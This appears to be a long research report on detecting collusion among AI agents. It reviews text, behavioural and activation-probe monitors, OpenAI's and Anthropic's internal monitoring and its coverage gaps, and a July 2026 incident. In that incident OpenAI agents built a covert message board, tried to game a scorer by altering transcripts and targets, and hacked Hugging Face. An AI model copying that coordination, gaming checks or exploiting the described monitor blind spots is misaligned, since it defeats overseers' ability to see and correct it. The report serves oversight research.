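Disagreement among experts limits what tests of monitors can establish. If experts disagree about what happened in a quarter of cases, a monitor that always matches one expert's labels has partly learned that expert's habits. Experiments in which researchers arrange the collusion avoid this problem, but the cases are less natural.

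### Monitors that read text

Mohsin and Rahman directly compared monitors on committees of agents that all ran on Qwen3-14B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an AI judge running on Mistral-Small-24B caught 25% of collusion attempts by reading the public discussion before the vote. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words caught 20%.

The monitors often had little to find in the discussions, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. To estimate how much the members' stated positions could reveal, the researchers labelled the position in each message and trained a classifier on the labels. It caught 5% of attempts. They treat this as the upper limit for anyone reading the public record, but the word counter did better, so the text evidently contains clues other than the members' stated positions.

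How well a monitor detects collusion also depends on when it scores the exchange. The AI judges had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it, where 1 is a perfect score. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the wrong option scored 0.990, because the researchers had defined successful collusion by those votes.

An offline monitor can fairly use outcomes, but in ordinary work nobody has marked in advance which outcome is wrong. A monitor that depends on outcomes will also miss failed attempts, which a company would want to know about. Here, 588 of the 1,000 attempts failed.

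### Statistics of behaviour

Some monitors track what agents do instead of what they write. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents in a bluffing game before and after they gain a secret tool for colluding. The colluders challenged others far less often, but their rate of bluffing changed only modestly, so an overseer who expected them to lie more would have been watching the wrong behaviour. The comparison is easier for researchers who know when the agents gained the tool than for an overseer who doesn't.

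Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, applied statistics to a real case. For about six weeks in mid-2026, agents that called themselves OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as a message board, where they relayed answers to research tasks. (This is a separate case from the board that OpenAI's agents set up in a package cache in July 2026.)

Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would explain. The test counts such pairs of edits, shuffles the agents' names among the edits many times, and compares the counts. The first attempt appeared to show strong coordination, with a p-value of about 0.0005, because the program had discarded every pair of edits by a single agent before the test began. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and no shuffle could exceed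 that number.

The corrected test gave the opposite result. Edits made close together came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. Yet the text of the edits showed a lot of cooperation. A search for the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer", found 4,320 edits that passed on information, or 31.6% of the total. The test may have missed this cooperation because it counted only edits, and an agent can use a message board just by reading it.

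The text search also failed at first. Murtuza's first list contained general words such as "message" and "reply", and it found only 33 edits. Three other mistakes distorted the early results. The program gave each edit a single label, so common labels hid rare ones. Mismatched page names and lost timestamps removed relevant events. The wiki's front page, which the agents and a moderator fought over, dominated the network statistics. An analyst of a company's own logs could easily make any of these mistakes, and should check any count of zero first.

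A more direct behavioural test builds on the work of Lowe and colleagues, who changed a message and measured the effect on its receiver. Denamganaï rewords a message without changing its meaning, then compares how the intended partner and an outsider react. The outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model, with the same public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes. If the wording contains a code, only the partner should react to the change.

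The size of the reaction is the total variation distance between the listener's choices before and after the rewording:

TV = ½ · Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) is the probability of action a after the original message and q(a) its probability after the reworded one. Suppose the partner holds its price 90% of the time after the original and 30% after the rewording, and otherwise lowers it. The partner's distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider holds its price half the time in both cases, its distance is zero, so the gap between the two listeners is 0.6.

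In the simulated markets, the average gap was between 0.48 and 0.59 when there was a code, and between −0.10 and −0.01 when there was none. These ranges are clearly separate, but Denamganaï planted the code and scripted the messages that carried it. The test can't detect a code that depends on what a message means and, like the test of Lowe and colleagues, it misses collusion without messages. It is better suited to checking a suspicious pair than to searching thousands of agents, because every check requires many replays.

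*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes combining several behavioural signals, including timing and patterns of tool use. The method is still a design and the paper's results are placeholders, so nobody knows yet how well the combination works.

### Probes of a model's internal states

A third group of monitors reads activations, the internal states of the agents' models. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones.

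In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees and tested them on a blackjack game in which one agent used table talk to signal the card count to another. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts with some examples as a guide and caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

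The probes did worse on tasks such as sabotaging code reviews and slanting news stories. On one model, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is rough because the test had only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of nearly 3%.

Mohsin and Rahman found a more basic problem with earlier tests of these probes. Every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues did not distinguish colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A detector based on a different published method, AcMAS, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

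A probe trained on data that included refusers caught 86% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61, because it had mostly been detecting the instruction. The probe could still be useful if an attacker has slipped an instruction to an agent without the company's knowledge, but an alarm would not show whether the agent obeyed.

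To isolate the decision to join, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each one choose. A probe trained on these choices caught 45% of attempts in the committee test, and adding more examples did not help.

The researchers also trained some agents' models to have a collusive goal and removed the instruction to collude. The probe that had mostly detected instructions still distinguished these agents from harmlessly trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. It must therefore respond to something besides the instruction. That could be the goal or some trace of the colluders' writing style left by the training, but the experiment doesn't show which.

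Probes have done worst on collusion that nobody requested. Rose and colleagues tested pairs of agents that were supposed to check each other's work but sometimes approved work they couldn't verify. Three of the team's five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.728. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on similar episodes, while a word counter scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly.

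Rose and colleagues, by contrast, found collusion spelled out in only 2 of 229 episodes. The two results may be compatible, because they searched only the agents' written justifications and reflections, while the word counter was also given the messages between agents. If so, a monitor that read only an agent's explanation of its verdict would have missed messages that anyone could understand.

These methods place very different demands on an organisation's records:

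| Method | Access needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | Messages, and preferably full transcripts | Plans that agents never write down |
| Statistics of behaviour | Logs of actions with reliable identities and times | Cooperation that leaves no unusual pattern |
| Replaying reworded messages | Full logged prompts and a copy of the receiver's model | Codes that depend on meaning, and collusion without messages |
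| Probing activations | Internal states of every agent as it writes | Whether an agent acted on an instruction it received |

A company that rents a model from another firm usually can't see the model's activations, but an AI developer can record them for its own models. Activations take up far more space than text. The raw activations from Mohsin and Rahman's experiments come to about 120 GB, more than 2,000 times the size of the text from the paper-writing run described earlier. A developer could save space by calculating the probe's score as the agent writes and storing only that.

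### False alarms when harm is rare

Harmful exchanges are probably rare on a company's systems, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 100,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it catches 9.5 harmful exchanges and raises 999.9 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

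9.5 / (9.5 + 999.9) = 0.94%

At the half-hour per log that the Who&When experts needed, people would spend about 460 hours reading these alerts.

The next table applies the catch rates from Mohsin and Rahman to the same 100,000 exchanges, treating each exchange as if it were one of their committees.

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
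| AI judge reading text (Mistral) | 1% | 2.5 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Probe that mostly reads the instruction | 1% | 8.6 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The same probe | 0.1% | 7.0 of 10 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Probe trained on agents' choices | 1% | 4.5 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| The same probe | 0.1% | 2.4 of 10 | 100 | 2.3% |

For the probe that responds mostly to the instruction, the stricter 0.1% threshold removes 900 false alarms but misses 1.6 more harmful exchanges. That looks like a good trade, but the figures at 0.1% are less certain because the researchers set that threshold with 3,894 harmless committees, and 0.1% of those is only about four.

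A second stage can do better than a stricter threshold if it has more information. Suppose a second monitor examines the 1,009 alerts from the original example with access to the linked transcripts, and keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. People then receive about 8.6 real alerts and 50 false ones, so nearly 15% of the alerts they read are real, and the reading takes about 27 hours instead of 460. The second monitor can't recover the half a case that the first one missed on average, and it discards about one more.

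The improvement depends on the second monitor making different mistakes from the first. If both read the same text and flag the same things, the second might pass on half of the false alarms instead of 5%. People would then receive 500 false alarms, and only 1.7% of the cases sent to them would be real.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on whether the monitor reviews exchanges singly or in groups. Suppose the 100,000 exchanges fall into 1,000 groups of 100, and all 10 harmful ones are in the same group. With the same error rates, a monitor that reviews whole groups raises about 10 false alarms and has a 95% chance of flagging the harmful group, so almost 9% of its alerts are correct. People have about 1,100 exchanges to read, slightly more than before, but they can read related ones together. The drawback is that if the monitor misses the harmful group, it misses all 10 harmful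 exchanges.

### Monitors that share a model with the agents

A company may find it convenient to run its monitor on the same model as its agents. Copies of one model often make the same choices, so the monitor might accept reasoning that a different model would flag. It might also more easily detect shortcuts that it would take itself. There is little evidence on whether sharing a model helps or hinders monitoring, and none of it comes from an experiment designed to settle the question.

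Mohsin and Rahman report the results most suggestive of leniency. Their agents ran on Qwen3-14B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a judge on the same model caught 10% of collusion attempts, while a judge on Mistral-Small-24B caught 25%. But the Mistral model is larger, which could explain the difference. Both judges had an AUROC of 0.67, so the Qwen judge was no worse overall at ranking colluding committees above harmless ones, and did worse only among the most suspicious cases.

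A judge that was equally lenient towards every agent running on the same model as itself would not have lost accuracy in this test. It would have given lower scores to honest and colluding committees alike, and the researchers would have lowered the threshold to match. Leniency does harm when the judge is especially lenient towards agents that collude, or when a company applies a threshold it set using agents that run on another model.

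Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a judge could often spot mistakes made by its own model. In their automatically generated teams, the agents and the judge all ran on GPT-4o. When given the whole log, the judge identified the agent responsible for the failure in 51% to 54% of cases, compared with 29% for a random guess. However, the judge was told that the task had failed, and it had to blame one of the agents. A monitor of everyday work can conclude that nothing is wrong, so leniency towards its own model could affect its verdicts much more.

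A fair test of whether monitors are lenient towards agents running on their own model would use two models, A and B, as both agents and monitors. Each monitor would read the same transcripts, at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose monitor A catches 50% of collusion among A's agents and 60% among B's, while monitor B catches 80% among A's and 70% among B's. B is the better monitor in both cases, but each catches 10 percentage points less when the agents run on its own model. Mohsin and Rahman's comparison of the two judges covers only agents running on Qwen3-14B, so it can't separate leniency from a difference in ability. A company that already runs agents on two models could do the full test with its existing monitors. Until then, using a different model for the second stage is an easy precaution.

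## The monitoring that companies run on their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both have AI models review what their agents do and flag cases for people to examine. Nearly all the published figures on this monitoring come from the two companies themselves, which count different things.

### OpenAI's monitor of coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. For each run, it received everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and chain of thought. It worked offline, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the delay as up to 30 minutes after a run ends.

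Monitors seem to do much better when they can read an agent's reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by METR in which this access raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these figures that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs for review.

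The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected scheming. OpenAI's main evidence for the monitor's quality is that it flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, and some they had not. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

OpenAI said that the monitor covered all but 0.1% of internal coding traffic, and that the exceptions were mostly custom or local set-ups. That figure left out other kinds of work. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has since extended its requirements to training and evaluations that involve tools. But Pistillo and colleagues note that the company claims to monitor only "most" deployment settings, and that its agents have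 launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

### One run at a time

OpenAI counts its results in runs and conversations, and the monitor it describes receives the context of one conversation. OpenAI does not describe combining records from different runs, so the monitor appears to evaluate each run separately.

The monitor can still detect some cooperation. If an agent reads another agent's message, the message appears in the reader's transcript, where the monitor can flag it. OpenAI found agents that called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. The caller's transcript would contain both the request and the answer.

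But the monitor would not show whether the same agent had sent the message to 500 others, or what they did with it. It would also miss a forbidden task that several agents had split into harmless-looking parts. A total of 1,000 alerts could mean that OpenAI had 1,000 separate problems, or a few groups of agents that each set off hundreds.

Chan and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap in 2024. A real-time monitor would use agents' identifiers to track which agents took part in an interaction, and raise an alert when a measure of their collective activity passed a threshold. One possible measure is the number of undeclared links between agents working on unrelated tasks. The company could then pause the activity until a person confirmed having approved it, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud.

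On an online forum, a reader asked an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the monitor why a model that had started scheming would report on itself, since monitoring exists because people don't trust the models. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but still thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models, partly because the misbehaviour OpenAI saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task. The researcher added that, in practice, several monitors read every run, and some of them are older models.

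This is a sensible precaution, and its value depends on how often an older model flags something that the newest one passes, a figure OpenAI could publish. Another reader warned that small models trained to imitate a newer one might inherit its faults, so a different model is not necessarily an independent monitor. Extra monitors also don't help detect patterns that span several runs if each monitor reads one run at a time.

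### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covers several kinds of internal monitoring, including offline review of its coding tool Claude Code and checks on proposed code changes. By August, the company was running two offline monitors over a wider range of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, gives the sampling rates.

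| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

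The second column matters as much as the third for detecting cooperation. A monitor that reads only a model's output has what an agent thought and wrote, but not what it received. Unless the agent quotes or describes another agent's message, the monitor has the reply without the message that prompted it. The monitor that also reads the input would have that message, but it covers only a sample of the traffic.

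Sampling makes a monitor especially unlikely to read both sides of an exchange. If Anthropic picks steps independently at random and samples 25% of them, then in 6.25% of cases (0.25 × 0.25) the monitor would read both the step in which one agent sends a message and the step in which another acts on it. At a rate of 0.2%, it would read both in one case in 250,000.

Large groups are easier to notice. If 1,200 agents each take a single step, a 0.2% sample has a 91% chance of including at least one of them. But on average it includes only two or three, which would give a reviewer little idea of the group's size. A company could do better by sampling whole groups, so that whenever the monitor picks one agent's run, it also reads the runs linked to it.

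In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, the researcher found that the monitoring entirely missed calls to sub-agents, which are agents started by other agents. Some of the flaws found in the test have since been fixed.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a separate incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents that could skip permission checks. People discovered the sub-agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could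 confirm this.

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of internal work by its most advanced agents. The company had also built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier works in real time, but it looks for a particular kind of act by one agent, and agents can cooperate without trying to probe or escape a test environment.

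### From an alert to a person

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of these, and other AI models filter and summarise the rest. The monitors flag one to two of every thousand transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At that volume, people read about one transcript in every one to two million.

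OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts over five months average about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the two figures cover different periods and different stages of review. The number of cases that reach people may also depend more on how many they have time to read than on how much the agents do.

The speed of review also matters. Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week of the run, and within a few days when a model is new. OpenAI's agents used their message board for about a week in July, so a review at that pace could have started after the agents had finished.

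A later incident at OpenAI shows that quick review is not enough either. In September, an agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a sudden surge of alerts. If one incident produced 5,000 alerts and people could review only 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks, though they concede that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Cooperation between agents is a likely cause of such a surge, because hundreds of agents may do similar things at once. Grouping the alerts from one incident would let people investigate one large case instead of thousands of small ones.

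People also make mistakes when they review warnings. When Anthropic reviewed the simulated tasks it uses to train its models, it found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic acknowledges it has not extensively tested the summarising and human-review stages of its offline monitoring. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

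### How a company could show that its monitoring works

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. GovAI objects that the published results cover only part of the process. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it.

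A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of attacks, the filters pass on half of those, and reviewers recognise three-quarters of what they receive (the last two figures are invented). The share of attacks that people catch is

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 30%

If the monitor reads only a quarter of the relevant traffic, the share falls to 7.5%. A company could truthfully publish the 80% figure and still give readers a much too favourable impression.

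GovAI recommends that companies report how much of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment. It also recommends reporting what share of synthetic attacks reaches human reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. These figures are of little use unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the whole process by placing deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among the agents' real work and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. American airports already run a similar test by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. These tests probably make detection look better than it is, since people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor result would therefore be strong evidence that detection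 is weak.

Either proposal would measure how well a company detects cooperation only if some of the planted cases involved several agents. A suitable test might spread one harmful task over five transcripts, none of which looks suspicious alone, and count how often reviewers connect them. A monitor that judges each run separately would probably fail this test, even if it did well on the usual synthetic attacks.

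### Google DeepMind, Meta and outside reviewers

Much less is public about other companies. GovAI knew of no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had published information about its offline monitoring. Google DeepMind published a roadmap for controlling AI agents in June 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI monitors now do most of the reviewing. But a plan is no substitute for figures on how many runs the monitors read or how many alerts reach people.

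There have been incidents to report, despite the silence. Charnock and colleagues mention a Meta model that reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment and compromised another company's systems. Pistillo and colleagues cite news reports that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Outsiders have added a little information. METR, a nonprofit, examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their participation, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access as unprecedented, covering the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge, and that they plausibly had a motive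 to do so. This judgement is about what agents could do in early 2026, and METR made it before the incidents of the summer.

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want independent assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because companies change their monitoring so often that findings from a single visit soon go out of date. Evaluators would check which traffic the monitors cover, including calls to sub-agents, and whether flags reach people quickly enough. Their reports could replace some of the companies' own figures if the companies do not redact the decisive evidence. Pistillo and colleagues say that most of that evidence was redacted in METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

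### The case for logging all internal use

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay, argues that companies should at least log every internal use of their most advanced models, search the logs for signs of scheming and follow up on what they find. As models become more capable, it says, companies will probably also need real-time controls that can step in. The essay compares an AI company to a laboratory working with pathogens that might escape, unlike a carmaker, which can test a prototype on its own campus without endangering pedestrians elsewhere. An agent may even be writing the security code meant to contain it.

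The essay's claim that internal use goes largely unmonitored is no longer true of OpenAI's coding agents, but the events of 2026 support its argument for complete logs. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. A follow-up letter from US Representative Casar's office points out that the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

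That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's regular monitoring had caught none of the four incidents. The company was able to find them later because it still had the transcripts, which it did not have in the case of the deleted jobs.

Complete logs matter more when agents cooperate, because an organisation that logs only half of its agents may have only one side of many exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company is moving towards keeping customer data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some campaigns consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The same reasoning applies to the company's own agents.

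The most obvious objection is cost, which applies mainly to reading the logs rather than storing them. Charnock and colleagues note that having the most capable monitors read all traffic is very expensive, so companies run cheaper ones broadly and keep the best for high-risk work. A company can store everything, analyse a sample and return to the rest for evidence when something goes wrong, though it gets no early warning from the logs it hasn't read.

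Real-time controls can delay an agent, but reviewing its logs offline does not. Pistillo and colleagues expect monitors that block more actions to slow the work down. Companies already face delays, and Anthropic reports that its agents' sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor could eventually check actions before they take effect if it became faster.

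Concerns about confidentiality are harder to answer. Logs can leak, and courts can demand records that a company would rather keep private. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company can reduce its exposure by monitoring in real time, which Chan and colleagues point out doesn't require keeping activity logs. This works poorly for monitoring cooperation, because the significance of a message may become clear only days later, when another agent uses it. Restricting who can open the logs protects the company's secrets and weakens monitoring less.

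A reader in the forum discussion of OpenAI's monitor asked whether publishing how the monitoring works might teach future models how closely people watch them. The OpenAI researcher replied that making monitoring an industry norm seemed more important. Anthropic admits in its public risk report that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but leaves out the details to keep them out of search engines and training data.

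### What companies must report about internal use

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to share safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office and to have qualified independent evaluators test the models.

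As described by Charnock and colleagues and by Pistillo and colleagues, neither duty specifically covers interaction between agents. A summary of catastrophic risk might mention such interaction, but a company could apparently meet the Californian requirement without saying whether its monitors link one run to another.

More specific requirements may follow. In November 2026, a Californian state agency recommended making companies report how autonomously AI carries out their research. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard that would also cover the speed and reliability of human review. Among other things, they propose measuring how much computing power agents can use for experiments without a person's approval, both for single agents and for groups that can coordinate. To report the figure for groups, a company would first have to know which of its agents can work together.

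## The July 2026 message board at OpenAI: how the agents cooperated

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work separately began to cooperate through a message board of their own. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety.

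### Notes in a package store

OpenAI's agents installed software from a package cache called Artifactory, and many of them had the same credentials for it.

On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It doubted it would get an answer, and its chain of thought, quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes the words "likely no". The next day, other agents found notes like this one and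 began to leave their own. Their ordinary credentials let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw.

OpenAI thinks the agents learned to cooperate in training and then did so where they shouldn't have. The company trains its models to divide work with other agents and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It later found that, in rare cases, agents without this tool had found their own way to communicate. An agent would leave a note in some shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent would find the note and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

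This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm unless a similar model is trained without the tool. OpenAI also found that agents in the same training run increasingly probed their surroundings when a task was blocked, and that habit alone might have led them to leave notes.

By 4 July, heavy use by agents had made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which erased everything on the old board. A new board appeared two days later. The model behind it had trained while the old board was in use, so the habit of using a board may have remained after the notes were erased.

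### Why the agents looked for help

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

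One agent had to exploit a flaw in a program called PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer. It concluded that this was impossible, because the program discarded the data that the flaw affected. By then it had discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory, and it had noticed other agents using the same server. It reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks". At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a request for help. (OpenAI's timeline puts the first message-board entry at 16:01. That is about when, by the account of Wijk and colleagues, the agent was making test folders, so the two accounts are probably compatible.)

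Other agents had begun exchanging messages about five hours before the request. They did this by asking Artifactory for discussion pages with made-up names, and the server stored the names. The agent that asked for help didn't know about this, and its board soon became far more popular. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many expressed excitement at finding one another. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its reasoning. The agent that started the board took the sudden traffic to mean that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and seems not to have realised that they were copying it.

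Impossible tasks were common. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw can't lead to the flag in about 30% to 40% of cases. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any of its models. The second figure may be lower because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it, so a task could count as solved even if its specified flaw was useless.

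Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks (198 / 0.93), including no more than 15 of the other 700. Agents with a task they could solve had little reason to look for other agents. OpenAI also found that agents that could work for longer were more likely to join the board. The 1,200 participants were therefore a small and unusual fraction of the agents running that week, and their behaviour shows what agents do when they are stuck and have plenty of time.

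### Cheating a check that did not exist

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the scorer would have given them full marks for submitting the flag, because it did not check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified flaw. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would make this check and fail any agent that had not used the flaw.

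The mistake gave agents with different tasks a common objective. A general way to deceive the scorer would have helped them all, while a solution to one agent's task would have been useless to most of the others. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag's first appearance in their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of the work on the board therefore went into replacing the target programs with easier ones, interfering with the scorer, or altering transcripts.

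The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs or clues to how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack, and the share soon passed 90%. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack.

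Wijk and colleagues never saw the agents find a general way past the scorer, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve the agents' scores. The agents showed that they could organise a large project, though they based it on a false belief.

### Names, mailboxes and signatures

Agents gave themselves names, often taken from their tasks. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841. The agents began their messages with "zz", apparently because their usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages first.

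A question usually included the names of the sender and addressee and ended with the label to put on a reply. Agent 9180, for example, asked LIBRAW42535 for details of an exploit and gave "zzANSWER9180" as its reply label. LIBRAW42535 answered that it was working on different software, but offered to review what 9180 had. These labels also let an overseer match each reply to its question.

Sharing files was more cumbersome, because each message had to fit into a folder name. Agents encoded a file as text, cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each one separately. Pieces of files therefore make up most of the 1.2 million entries that Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI.

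By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level folders had grown to 14 megabytes. One agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it, and announced this on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E created one too, apparently independently. Another agent with the same task began to use 23619E's mailbox, and within hours others were copying the arrangement. One later mailbox received 124 entries. Copies of one model often make the same choices, so some of what looks like a shared custom may be agents having the same idea separately. In this case, though, at least one agent's reasoning shows that it had looked at another's mailbox and decided to copy it.

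The agents could post under any name. On 13 July, one reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unintended action. Some agents then adopted digital signatures. An agent creates two linked keys, posts the public one beside its name and uses the private one to sign its messages. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message, but not which agent that holder is, because an impostor can also post a key beside any name. At least 19 agents had posted public keys by the end of 13 July, and the board contained 429 signed messages, well under 1% of the total. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

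### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the founder's task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], with part of its name redacted. To pass on its research, PHASEONE10841 posted a file of notes for the new agent. PHASEONE[big] then reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and sent out hundreds of assignments.

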